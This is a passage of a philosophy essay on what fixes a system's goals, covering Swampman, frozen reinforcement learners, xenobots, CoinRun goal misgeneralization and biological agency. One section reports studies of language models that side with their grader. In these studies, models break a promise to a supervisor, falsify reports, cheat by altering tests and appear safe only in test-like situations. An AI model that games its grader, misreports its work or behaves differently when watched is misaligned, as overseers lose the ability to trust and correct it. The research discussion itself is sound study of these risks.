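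After a few meals, reaching for grapes has helped keep the accurate macaque alive and has reinforced its habit, so getting grapes becomes a task function. Shea therefore has to deny goals to swamp creatures only for a short time. He also limits the claim to simple systems and allows that a swamp human might have conscious thoughts from the start.

Very short histories matter in nature too. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini describe a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar. The ability seems to have a function at once, but on the selected-effects theory it has none until selection has favoured it. Shea can say that it contributes to a task function as soon as the sugar has helped keep this one bacterium alive.

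A defender of the organisational account can reply to Shea that a macaque that reaches inaccurately will starve, so its reaching is bad for it even before it has any history. Shea objects that almost any effect would help an animal survive in some circumstances, and that a future benefit can't explain why the animal behaves as it does now. He is right about the explanation, but a standard doesn't have to explain the behaviour it applies to, and the macaque already needs food. Shea's argument works better against accounts based only on what a system reliably does.

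### A frozen learner and its imitator

Engineers often train a reinforcement learner until it performs well enough and then fix its weights, so it can no longer learn. Butlin still counts such a "frozen" system as an agent, because its behavior results from a learning process that was sensitive to instrumental value. He considers defining agents by their capacity to learn instead. On that definition, a new system that still moves at random would already be an agent, while a frozen one, however skilled, would no longer be one. Butlin sees some appeal in this but prefers to start with actions, which he defines by how they came about.

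Suppose engineers record everything the frozen system does and use supervised learning to train another network to imitate it. In the example of the two routes, a machine learned to choose a2, which earned nothing itself but led to a state where a4 earned 10. The imitator's training examples would pair the first state with a2 and the second with a4. Training would correct the imitator whenever it failed to choose a2 in the first state, and the correction would be the same even if a2 led to no later reward. Butlin denies that the imitator is an agent. The value of a2 helps to explain the imitator's choice, but only because that value influenced the system that supplied the examples.

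An imitator would normally end up with different weights from the original. If training happened to produce exactly the same weights, the two machines would be identical and neither could learn any more, yet Butlin would have to say that only one had a goal. Unlike Swampman, the imitator has a history of learning, but it is not the kind that Butlin requires.

The difference matters if a2 stops being rewarded. Both machines will keep choosing a2 forever, but only the frozen learner will be making a mistake, because its training preserved a2 for the reward that followed. The imitator will still be matching the examples, which is what its training preserved.

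Some people who tie goals to history may have reason to disagree. If an engineer copied the learner's weights directly onto another computer, the new machine would surely have whatever goal the old one had. Training by example is a slower way to pass on the same dispositions, and it passes on a2 only because the learner was once rewarded for a2. Millikan allows copies to inherit functions, and Shea's account covers behaviour that people pass on culturally. Butlin could reply that direct copying transfers weights that reward shaped, whereas imitation builds new weights using different feedback. That difference is real, but it seems too small to settle whether a system has a goal.

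Butlin does have a reason for looking at a system's history rather than at what happens inside it when it acts. The image classifier AlexNet and the game-player DQN both do very little reasoning before each output, so an account based on that reasoning would struggle to distinguish them. But DQN's network, unlike AlexNet's, computes numbers that rise and fall with later reward. Someone who ignored history could use this difference to distinguish the two systems, but not to distinguish the frozen learner from its identical imitator.

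### How past success could set a standard

The case for history rests on the idea that what explains a behaviour can also provide a standard for it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system still does B because doing B brought about G in the past.
2. B has many effects, but its having brought about G is what explains why the system still does it.
3. So G differs from B's other effects in a way that doesn't depend on any observer's interests.
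4. B may fail to bring about G on a particular occasion, and the explanation in step 1 will still be true.
5. So G is a non-arbitrary standard that B can meet or miss.

Butlin derives a goal for a whole system by applying this reasoning to everything the system does over an episode, with greater total reward in place of G.

The last step is the doubtful one, because steps 1 to 4 can all be true of Boorse's gas leak, which has no standard to meet. Requiring selection or learning excludes the leak, and Shea has a reason for grouping those processes together. A sceptic could accept that and still ask why anything ought to keep doing what its predecessors did.

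The argument is most convincing when something breaks. The thermostat stuck at 30°C is faulty judged by its past, but not by its present behaviour. A theory that leaves out history needs another basis for calling the thermostat faulty, such as what its users now want.

### Functions without a past

The opposing argument is that goals should not depend on history. We ascribe goals to explain and predict what systems do, and systems with the same structure behave the same way whatever their histories.

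In *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, Cao supports this argument by pointing to scientific practice. Psychologists and neuroscientists freely attribute representations to animals without mentioning their evolutionary history, so the concept they use seems to be about the present. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Millikan can reply, as she did about Harvey, that scientists can attribute a function without thinking about what it depends on. Scientists also usually study ordinary members of a species, whose history they can take for granted.

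Cao suggests that a trait's function is what it is currently under selection pressure to do, regardless of past selection. Biologists picture fitness as a landscape in which better-adapted organisms stand higher, and selection tends to push populations uphill. The present environment determines the landscape's shape. Machine learning has a similar landscape, which shows how well each setting of the weights scores on the measure used in training. For Cao, the systems at a nearby peak show what the traits of systems lower down are supposed to do.

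This proposal would let us say that the inaccurate macaque is making a mistake as soon as it appears. Learning will push it towards reaching straight for the grape, and selection would favour macaques that did so. But the proposal has trouble with the frozen learner, because nothing is changing its weights. We could ask how they would change if training resumed, but an engineer could resume training with any reward. To say which reward is relevant, we would have to look at how the system was trained or at what people want from it.

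*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) bases an AI system's function on what people want it to do. The proposal concerns interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal states of AI models do and represent. An AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. For example, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next piece of text.

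A component inside the system has a deployment function if it contributes to the function of the whole, even if nobody knows what the component does. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted the concrete to withstand the sea, so on this proposal the minerals had the function of forming the plates.

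The proposal's main argument is that interpretability researchers want to predict failures and make models more useful, so they need to know how a component contributes to the task people now use the model for, which may differ from what training stabilised. This is a good reason to have the concept of a deployment function. The concept also lets us say that a component is malfunctioning, which we can't do just by listing its effects.

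Deployment functions are less suitable as a replacement for etiological functions. If a model fails at its task because training gave it a disposition to do something else, we can use its deployment function to identify the failure but not what the model was doing instead, which researchers also need to know to predict the next failure. The purpose also belongs to the users, as a knife's purpose does, and can change without any change in the model. The frozen learner and its imitator would have the same deployment function if people used them for the same task. Deployment functions also don't help with Swampman, because nobody designed him or uses him for anything.

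The definition still depends partly on history, because it mentions design. A designer's purpose from ten years ago is as much a part of a machine's past as its training is. To avoid history altogether, we would have to count only present use.

### Frog cells in a new form

Swampman is hypothetical, but biologists have made living things whose overall form has no evolutionary history. They are called xenobots, after the African clawed frog *Xenopus laevis*, and consist of cells from its embryos.

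The first xenobots are a poor test of whether a goal requires a history, because they had a history of selection. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues started with random designs in a computer simulation. They scored each design by how far it travelled in ten seconds and repeatedly replaced the worse ones with altered copies of the better ones. They then built some of the winners from frog skin and heart muscle cells. When these xenobots crawled across a dish, they were doing what their designs had been selected for and what people had designed them to do.

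A simpler kind of xenobot is closer to Swampman. A piece of tissue removed from an early frog embryo and kept in salty water forms a ball and grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that make it swim. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, emphasise that nobody sculpts these balls or alters their genes, and that selection has never acted on them in this form.

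These balls of cells can make more of themselves. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of these cells into piles, and the larger piles grew into new swimming balls within five days. No new balls formed when the loose cells were alone. The process stopped after one generation in four of five trials and after two in the other, because the offspring became too small to swim.

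The selected-effects theory gives us no reason to say that the xenobots failed when they stopped replicating, because selection never favoured their piling up cells, which is a side effect of swimming. The organisational account gives us no reason either. Xenobots live for about two weeks on energy stored in the egg, so neither swimming nor making piles helps to keep them alive. But xenobots can also close their wounds, and a defender of the organisational account could say that a xenobot that doesn't do so is failing by its own standard.

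It is also doubtful that xenobots pursue anything in Nagel's sense. *Biological Robots* (2022) notes that they sometimes seem to take an interest in an object and examine it, but that xenobots at the time had no known mechanism linking sensation to movement. Pai and colleagues have since found that xenobots, unlike frog embryos of the same age, change how they move in response to sound. There is no sign yet that this response helps them reach any particular outcome.

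According to *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, evolution produced the xenobot's cells, which form a flat skin when other cells constrain them and a swimming creature when they are on their own. A historical theorist can therefore say that a xenobot's parts have functions while the whole has no goal. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which develops a general theory of agency, treats xenobots as a stress test for such theories rather than as decisive evidence, and that seems right for now. A better test would be a xenobot that reached some outcome by various routes without having been selected or trained to do so. Such a xenobot may be possible soon, since researchers have begun to put nerve cells into xenobots, as *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* describes.

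### What knowing the past adds

We can make progress by asking whether a system's history helps us predict what it will do in new conditions once we know its present structure. If it does, a theory of goals that ignores history leaves out something about how the system works.

Knowing a system's history helps us predict what it will do when we don't know its structure. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online essay, gives the example of gas molecules that happen to form the symbols "1+1=2". If we thought someone had arranged them, we might expect another sum to follow, but if we know they got there by chance, we expect the symbols to disperse. We could predict the dispersal just as well from the positions and speeds of the molecules, without knowing their history.

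The xenobots show the same thing in a real experiment. Nothing in the history of frogs suggested that loose frog cells could replicate in this way. When Kriegman and colleagues wanted xenobots that would replicate for longer, they simulated the physics of different shapes, and a ball with a piece missing, like a letter C, did best. The ones they built replicated for up to four generations instead of two. The prediction came from present structure, but the researchers could expect one batch of cells to behave like another because both came from frogs. Millikan says this sort of inference depends on shared history.

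In the strict case, where we know the whole structure, history adds nothing to prediction. The frozen learner and its identical imitator give the same output for every input, including inputs new to both. If they could still learn, they might diverge, but only if their learning rules or feedback differed, and those would be present differences too. So anyone who thinks that goals require a history should give up the claim that history improves prediction in such cases.

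That would still leave an explanation of how the system came to have its structure, which nobody disputes, and a standard for judging what it does. A property can depend on the past without affecting the future. For example, a footprint and a hollow of the same shape formed by chance will hold the same amount of rain, but only one of them is a footprint. The question is whether having a goal depends on the past in the same way.

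Millikan considers whether this is only a question about words. She recalls William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps its belly towards him. Whether he has gone round the squirrel depends on whether "round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, or passing its front, sides and back. These usually go together, and when they don't, we can choose what to say. Selection, learning and reliable pursuit of an outcome also usually go together, but not in Swampman. Millikan answers that kinds with a shared history support scientific inferences that would fail for Swampman. But we don't need those inferences when we already know a system's structure, so her answer does not help in the strict case.

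The choice still affects which systems can make mistakes. An animal's present needs may supply a standard without history, and so may the users of a machine in use. But suppose everyone has forgotten the frozen learner, and it is still running in an empty building. The action a4 no longer earns anything, and the machine keeps choosing a2. It has no needs and no users, so only its history could make choosing a2 a mistake.

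## What fixes the content of a system's goal

The frozen learner in the empty building keeps choosing a2 because a2 used to lead to a reward of 10. If this history gives it a goal, we should be able to say what the goal is. It could be the number itself, the event that the number was given for, or something else that happened at the same time. In the machine's history, these always occurred together.

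Frogs raise the same problem. The frog's ancestors caught flies, which were both food and small, dark, moving things. Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about which of these the frog's visual signal represents, and we can also ask which of them is the goal of the whole frog. A frog that swallows an inedible pellet has failed if its goal is food, but succeeded if its goal is small, dark things.

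Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for sugar water. The sweet taste makes it press again. Its ancestors came to like sweet things because sweet things contained calories, which helped them have offspring. If we fill the dispenser with saccharin, the rat gets the taste without the calories. If we sterilise the rat, it gets the calories but has no offspring. Whether its lever-pressing has succeeded depends on whether the goal was the taste, the calories or the offspring.

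The rat's candidate goals form a chain in which each helps to bring about the next, while the frog's are different descriptions of the thing it swallows. Trained machines can have both problems, because the reward follows from doing the task, and something irrelevant may accompany both the task and the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture instead of features of the disease.

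More observation of the same behaviour may not settle the content of a system's goal. Shea points out that researchers can agree about what an organism responds to and how it behaves, and still disagree about what it represents. For example, they dispute whether mirror neurons in the brain represent what another animal is trying to achieve or just the pattern of its movements.

### Two reward functions with the same training history

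For a reinforcement learner, we can state the problem exactly. A reward function assigns a number to each action the learner might take in each situation. Suppose a video game character runs through levels from left to right, and in training there is always a coin at the right-hand end. One reward function, R₁, gives 10 for touching the coin, and another, R₂, gives 10 for reaching the end of the level.

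| What happens | R₁ pays | R₂ pays |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is at the end, and the character gets there | 10 | 10 |
| The coin is at the end, and the character falls into a pit on the way | 0 | 0 |
| The coin is halfway, and the character jumps over it and runs to the end | 0 | 10 |
| The coin is halfway, and the character takes it and stops | 10 | 0 |

Only the first two rows ever occur in training. Now imagine training one copy of a learner with R₁ and another with R₂, using the same starting weights, the same levels and the same sequence of random numbers:

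1. The copies have the same weights, so they make the same first move.
2. The move has the same result for both, and R₁ and R₂ agree about every situation in training, so both copies receive the same reward.
3. The learning rule changes the weights using only the situations, moves and rewards so far, so it makes the same change in both.
4. The copies therefore have the same weights again, and the argument repeats for the next move.

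At the end of training, the two copies are identical. Temporal-difference learning fits step 3, and so does any other rule that uses the rewards a learner has received and not the code that calculates them. So we can't tell from the learner or the rewards it received whether it was rewarded for coins or for reaching the end.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports a well-known early experiment using a simple game called CoinRun. The researchers kept the coin at the right-hand end of every level during training, then moved it when they tested the agent. The agent could run straight past the coin and carry on competently to the end of the level. As Højmark and colleagues summarise the result, it had learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

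Moving the coin around during training separates R₁ from R₂, because a learner trained with R₁ then gets no reward for running past the coin. But other reward functions will still agree with R₁ on all the new training levels. One of them might reward touching anything round and yellow. Adding more kinds of levels rules out some of these functions, but any finite set of levels will leave others.

### When the rewards are equal

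The CoinRun agent kept running right when the coin was moved, even though its rewards had never favoured that over seeking the coin. So something other than reward must have determined which it did.

One possibility is the behaviour that the learner started with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to describe how behaviours spread during a kind of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of the attempts, and that Ā is its average advantage, meaning roughly how far its rewards exceed the average for the group. After each batch of attempts, the behaviour's "log-weight", which measures how strongly the system tends towards it, rises by

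Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method.

Suppose an untrained agent runs right in 60 per cent of its attempts, seeks the coin in 10 per cent and wanders in the rest. While the coin is at the end, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward, so Ā is the same for both. But running right gains 0.6κηĀ from the first batch and seeking the coin gains 0.1κηĀ, so the more common behaviour grows six times as fast although it earns no more reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer dynamics".

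The Beam researchers predicted how behaviours would change more accurately when they combined how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning began with how much advantage it had under the reward. They compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs.

This makes it harder to identify a goal from a history of feedback. The rewards explain why the agent no longer wanders about, but not why it runs right instead of seeking the coin, because on this model that depends on where it started.

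Engineers can't reliably tell the difference from an agent's score either. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments with language models in four controlled environments. Some models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases, a model's normal score stayed the same or improved as it used the shortcut more often.

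### The task and the reward

Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but separating a task from the reward for doing it is much harder. Haas describes reward in machine learning as a way for researchers to tell a system what they want it to achieve. But the system's weights change in response to the reward it receives, whatever the researchers intended. A system that pursues the task and one that pursues the reward will both earn the reward when it is accurate, but the reward-seeker will earn more when it is inaccurate. Training can therefore favour pursuing the reward over doing the task. It can favour the reverse only if the reward-seeker misjudges what will be rewarded or wastes effort working it out.

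Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a way to separate the two after training. They studied language models trained with a "grader", an automatic process that scores their outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is a stricter condition than having reward as a goal in Butlin's sense, since the game-playing DQN need not represent the source of its score.

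Their method is to change a model's beliefs about what the grader wants. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code, *f*, and users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

(how often the first copy uses *f*) − (how often the second copy uses *f*)

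The result is positive if the model tends to follow the grader and negative if it tends to follow the users. The researchers often convert the rates to log-odds first, because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply be imitating an example. The conflict between the grader and the users is also essential, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties would want the same thing.

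Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks.

They then applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early stages to the late ones. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership.

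Another test was about honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs to break the promise to complete its task. Here the invented documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
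|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. On one style of code, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15 after the model learned to cheat.

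This is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so training on reward does not inevitably produce it.

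More varied training may favor reward-seeking, because finding out what the grader rewards works in almost any task, while running right works in one game. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Making it ten times rarer at the start multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

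Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several training pipelines. Such measurements could help test arguments about why traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative. In CoinRun, varying the levels teaches an agent that the coin matters and the end of the level doesn't. If *Physics of RL* is right about variety, the same remedy could make this other problem worse, because varied tasks may teach a model that the grader matters.

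Even "reward" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between seeking a high reward for the whole episode, seeking reinforcement of a particular action, and seeking to be deployed. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The difference could matter later, because the second kind of model has no reason to please graders once they stop supervising it or can no longer affect what it cares about.

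### Has the agent that runs past the coin failed?

For Butlin, a feature's function is the effect that stabilised it. If we apply the same test to goals, the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin, assuming that touching the coin triggered the reward. Reaching the end of the level always happened at the same time in training, but it didn't trigger the reward. An agent that runs past the coin is therefore failing to achieve its goal. The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar distinction with a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, green balls collect at the bottom, but they get there because they are small.

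The two identical copies make this verdict harder to accept. The copy trained with R₂ has the same weights and received the same rewards at the same moments, yet it would be succeeding when it ran past the coin. The imitator that learned from a frozen learner's moves at least received different feedback than the original did. The two copies differ only in a piece of code, and that difference never affected either of them. A defender of the test could reply that two people may receive identical letters from different senders, and there is still a fact about who wrote to whom. I think this reply works, but it means accepting that a system's goal can depend on something that never affected the system.

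The test also has to handle causal chains. Touching the coin produced a numerical reward, which changed the weights. Butlin ties a system's goal to greater reward over an episode. If "reward" means the number itself, an agent that no longer receives rewards after training can never achieve its goal, however many coins it collects. It seems more sensible to say the goal is whatever the reward was given for.

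We don't have to choose a single link in the chain for the rat, because learning and natural selection stabilised different things. Learning preserved the lever-pressing because it brought a sweet taste, while natural selection preserved the liking for sweetness because it brought calories and therefore offspring. A rat that drinks saccharin therefore achieves the goal that learning gave it, but its liking for sweetness fails to perform its function.

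Shea's approach to content gives another way to choose. In training, the agent succeeded when it got the coin. Suppose the inner state that steered it correlated with both the coin's position and the end of the level. The coin's position explains the success directly, whereas the end of the level explains it only if we add that the coin was there. By Shea's standard, the state therefore represents the coin's position. When the coin is moved, the agent gets the coin's position wrong and fails.

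Neander's view of the frog suggests the opposite answer. If nothing inside the agent responds to coins as such, its steering state can't represent a coin, just as she thinks the frog's signal can't represent food. The state may instead accurately represent the end of the level. If so, and if the agent's goal is the destination this state represents, the agent achieves its goal when it reaches the end. To decide whether this argument applies, researchers would have to find out whether the agent can detect coins.

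A simpler approach is to change the conditions and see which outcome the system still pursues. The CoinRun agent goes to the end of the level even when the coin is elsewhere, so on this approach its goal is to reach the end of the level, and it has succeeded. Højmark and colleagues use the same strategy when they set the grader against the users. This is the best approach for predicting what a system will do next, but as a theory of goals it has the same problem that Nagel's has with the thermostat stuck at 30°C. Whenever training produces a disposition that goes wrong in new conditions, the theory implies that the system has a new goal and is achieving it.

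The results can also depend on which condition the experimenter changes. An agent might run past a coin halfway through a level but turn back for one just before the end. Neither "the coin" nor "the end of the level" would then describe what it pursues.

Finally, we could accept that the goal is indeterminate. In every training level, the agent reached the coin by reaching the end, so perhaps its goal never distinguished between the two. If so, when the coin is moved, there is no fact about whether an agent that runs past it has failed. An agent that falls into a pit has still failed by either standard, just as a frog that catches nothing has failed whether its goal was flies, food or small dark things. Shea can accept some indeterminacy about the frog's signal, but indeterminacy about the coin seems harder to accept if we know that touching it triggered the reward.

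Further learning can sometimes narrow down what the goal could be. If we replace the rat's sugar water with something equally nourishing but tasteless, and the rat gradually stops pressing the lever, then the taste was probably keeping the habit going. This test relies on the rat's own likes and dislikes, whereas the CoinRun agent's reward comes from outside, so engineers who resume its training have to choose whether to reward collecting coins or reaching the end. What the agent learns next will reflect their choice and won't show which of the two it was pursuing before.

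## Which biological systems count as wholes with goals

A rat that stops pressing a lever once the water has lost its taste is changing its behaviour because of its results. Butlin's account gives goals only to systems with a history of doing something like this, which many living things can't do. Butlin developed the account for machines and left its application to biology for later, but he said it would count in the account's favour if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms, populations and parts of organisms did not.

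Butlin's two conditions are that a system's selective responses come from learning and that this learning is sensitive to instrumental value. A rat in a maze clearly meets both. The first turn brings no food, but the rat learns to take it because it leads to the turn that does. It is less clear whether Dretske's bird meets them. The bird pecks at a red pellet and tastes it at once, so its task is close to the slot-machine problem, which Butlin thinks is too simple to make a system an agent. A real bird would qualify because it also learns where to go to find pellets.

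Whether "most animals" pass therefore depends on how many species learn over several steps. Butlin notes that researchers use reinforcement-learning algorithms to explain how people and other animals learn what is valuable. But most animal species are insects, worms and other invertebrates, and biologists have tested only a tiny share of them.

### A bacterium and a plant

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* lists several chemicals that *E. coli* swims towards or away from. One receptor makes the bacterium swim towards aspartate, an amino acid, and away from metal ions. Another attracts it to serine and repels it from leucine. These responses are selective, and each swim changes what the bacterium senses next, whereas AlexNet's labels never change its next input. But as far as biologists know, a bacterium doesn't come to prefer a chemical because of what swimming towards it led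 to before, so it fails the first condition.

The scarlet gilia also fails the test, because no individual plant learns from the hawkmoth visits its paler flowers attract. Both organisms can still have task functions in Shea's sense, so there may be things they can fail at even if Butlin is right.

### Selection inside the body

Some processes inside an animal look much more like learning. Garson describes how the immune system starts with a vast number of antibodies of different shapes. When an antibody meets a foreign body that fits its shape, the system makes many more of that kind.

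Experience also changes groups of neurons. In experiments from the 1960s, researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the next few months, most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and they stayed that way after the cover came off. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that responded to either eye. The connections (synapses) from the open eye must have displaced those from the closed eye.

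Synapses don't multiply as antibodies do, but Garson's generalised theory doesn't require copying, so it can still give the surviving synapse the function of carrying signals from the open eye. He argues that selection among things that reproduce gives them functions because it explains why they are there and what would count as malfunctioning, and that selection among things that merely last gives them functions for the same reason. Millikan can reach a similar result by deriving the synapse's function from the evolved mechanism that produces it, but Garson thinks this extra step is unnecessary.

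Garson first avoided giving functions to rocks on a beach by saying that they are not a population, since none affects how long the others last. Neander then imagined a pile of rocks that grind against one another. Garson added that each member must affect many others, but critics replied that rocks in a tumbler do this too. He now says that members of a population affect one another by using a common resource. Synapses plausibly compete for the same target cell, but rocks in a tumbler don't use anything, so they are excluded. Still, it is hard to be confident in a condition that has been revised repeatedly to deal with counterexamples.

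On Butlin's account, neither the antibodies nor the kitten's neurons give their system a goal. An antibody multiplies because it fits something present now, not because it helped bring about a state in which a different antibody could do better. Likewise, the synapses strengthen or weaken depending on their current activity.

Garson's theory doesn't supply a goal for the whole animal either. He accepts that evolution could give an antibody the function of attacking foreign particles while selection within one body gives it the function of attacking healthy tissue. He considers such conflicts an interesting consequence of the theory, but they don't determine what the whole animal should do.

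Other groups of neurons are harder to exclude. The circuits that let a rat learn a maze do pass credit back from later steps to earlier ones, so they seem to meet both conditions by themselves. Butlin could say that the circuits only send signals to muscles, and that the rat goes through the maze. But he counts DQN as an agent, even though it only sends signals to a video game.

### A colony and a population

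In many ant species, a forager that finds food leaves a scent trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it if they find food too. Trails that don't lead to food fade.

Suppose the path from the nest forks twice before it reaches some food. The first fork has no food, but ants that chose correctly there return with food and mark the whole route. The correct branch at the first fork therefore gains scent because of the food beyond the second. Monte Carlo control credits choices similarly. If the trails are features of the colony, the colony seems to meet both of Butlin's conditions, even if no single ant learns.

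In Butlin's comparison of selection with learning, an evolving population corresponds to a learner. Whether the population has goals depends on whether selection favours a trait because of what it will let the population do later.

Imagine equal numbers of two kinds of plant. One leaves 1.1 offspring on average in each generation. The other leaves 0.9 because it uses some of its resources to enrich the soil, which after 20 generations would let every plant leave 3. Each generation multiplies the ratio of soil-enrichers to other plants by 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. After 20 generations there is only one soil-enricher for every 55 other plants, and both kinds then benefit equally from any improvement in the soil. Selection has treated the population like a learner with a discount factor of zero, which never gives up anything now for a later reward. (It can be less short-sighted if the benefit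 goes mainly to the soil-enrichers' own descendants.)

| System | Do its responses come from learning? | Does later payoff shape earlier outputs? | Does it have a goal on Butlin's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat in a maze | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium in a gradient | No | Not through learning | No |
| Scarlet gilia | No | Not through learning | No |
| Immune system selecting antibodies | In a broad sense | No | No |
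| Kitten's visual neurons | In a broad sense | No | No |
| Ant colony with scent trails | In a broad sense | Apparently | Probably |
| Evolving population | Only by analogy | Rarely | Generally not |

These verdicts are close to what Butlin hoped for, and the finding that a colony has a goal is not a problem for the test. But the bacterium and the plant fail only because they don't learn, so the test depends heavily on whether it is right to require learning.

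### What selection changes and what lives a life

When a rat learns a maze, the same animal runs the maze and is changed by the feedback. In natural selection, individual organisms interact with their environment, but the population changes. Butlin ascribes goals to whole systems because they go through episodes of interaction, which makes organisms better candidates than populations. If goals instead belonged to whatever the feedback modifies, selection could give them only to populations. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha also favours organisms over genes or groups as the main examples of biological agents, but he does so because organisms generally have unity of purpose.

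Some philosophers would object that selection doesn't explain anything about an individual organism. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) examines their argument, which comes from Elliott Sober. Suppose selection favoured striped zebras over plain ones. If it had favoured plain ones instead, a particular striped zebra would either never have existed or still have inherited stripes from the same parents. So selection explains why zebras have stripes but not why she does. If this is right, a history of selection seems a poor basis for saying what she herself is supposed to achieve.

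Birch thinks the argument relies on a bad test of whether one thing helps explain another. He imagines someone who can't get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Removing either obstacle alone would not get the traveller to Paris, so by Sober's test neither helps explain why the traveller is still in London.

The same test gives an absurd result about inheritance. Suppose that pale moths always die before they can breed. If a dark moth's parents had carried the gene for pale wings, the moth would not have existed, so it would not have been pale. The test therefore implies that its parents' genes don't help to explain its colour. Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which starts with the most plausible story in which the moth *is* pale and identifies the events that would have had to be different.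 These can include a different pattern of selection.

Birch's reply seems right, and Garson's position suggests that the dispute may matter less than it appears. Garson suspects that selection explains only facts about populations, but he still thinks the traits of individual animals have functions. If a population's history can set a standard for one zebra's stripes, it's not obvious why that history couldn't set one for the whole zebra.

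### A life as one long episode

If selection can give organisms standards, it is hard to exclude those that never learn. A plant that lives for one summer might leave 10 seeds if it flowers as soon as it can, and 100 if it first spends a month growing leaves. Growing leaves produces no seeds, but plants that grew leaves first left more descendants, so their descendants do it today.

This has the same structure as the example in which a machine learned to choose a2, which earned nothing, because a2 led to a reward of 10. Selection depends on how many offspring an organism has over its whole life, so it can favour an early act for its later payoff even if no individual ever learns. Monte Carlo control also uses totals from whole episodes, and Butlin accepts it as enough for agency.

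Selection scores only whole organisms, while Monte Carlo control keeps a separate average for each choice in each situation. But sexual reproduction recombines genes in every generation, so over many lives a gene for growing leaves first is tested alongside many different sets of other genes, and its success comes to reflect its own average effect.

Artificial evolution makes the line between selection and learning even harder to draw. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) describes simulated creatures whose neural networks start with no connections. Over 60,000 generations, selection and random mutation fit the networks to a task. An engineer could use this method to breed networks that play a video game, scoring each by its total points. We could then say that a population of networks evolved, or that one program learned to play by trying out many networks. It would be strange if the winning network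 had a goal under one description but not the other.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also bring selection and learning together, but they doubt that maximising reward is the right model and draw instead on an open-ended search for novelty. That would weaken the comparison between offspring and reward, though it wouldn't give learning a special status.

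### Independence from the information that built it

To explain why an agent must learn, Butlin suggests that it should be partly independent of the information that went into its initial form. If hawkmoths died out, each gilia would go on fading every summer, because its behaviour depends on what happened to its ancestors. A bird's behaviour depends on what it has found out for itself, so it would soon stop eating red pellets if they began to taste bad.

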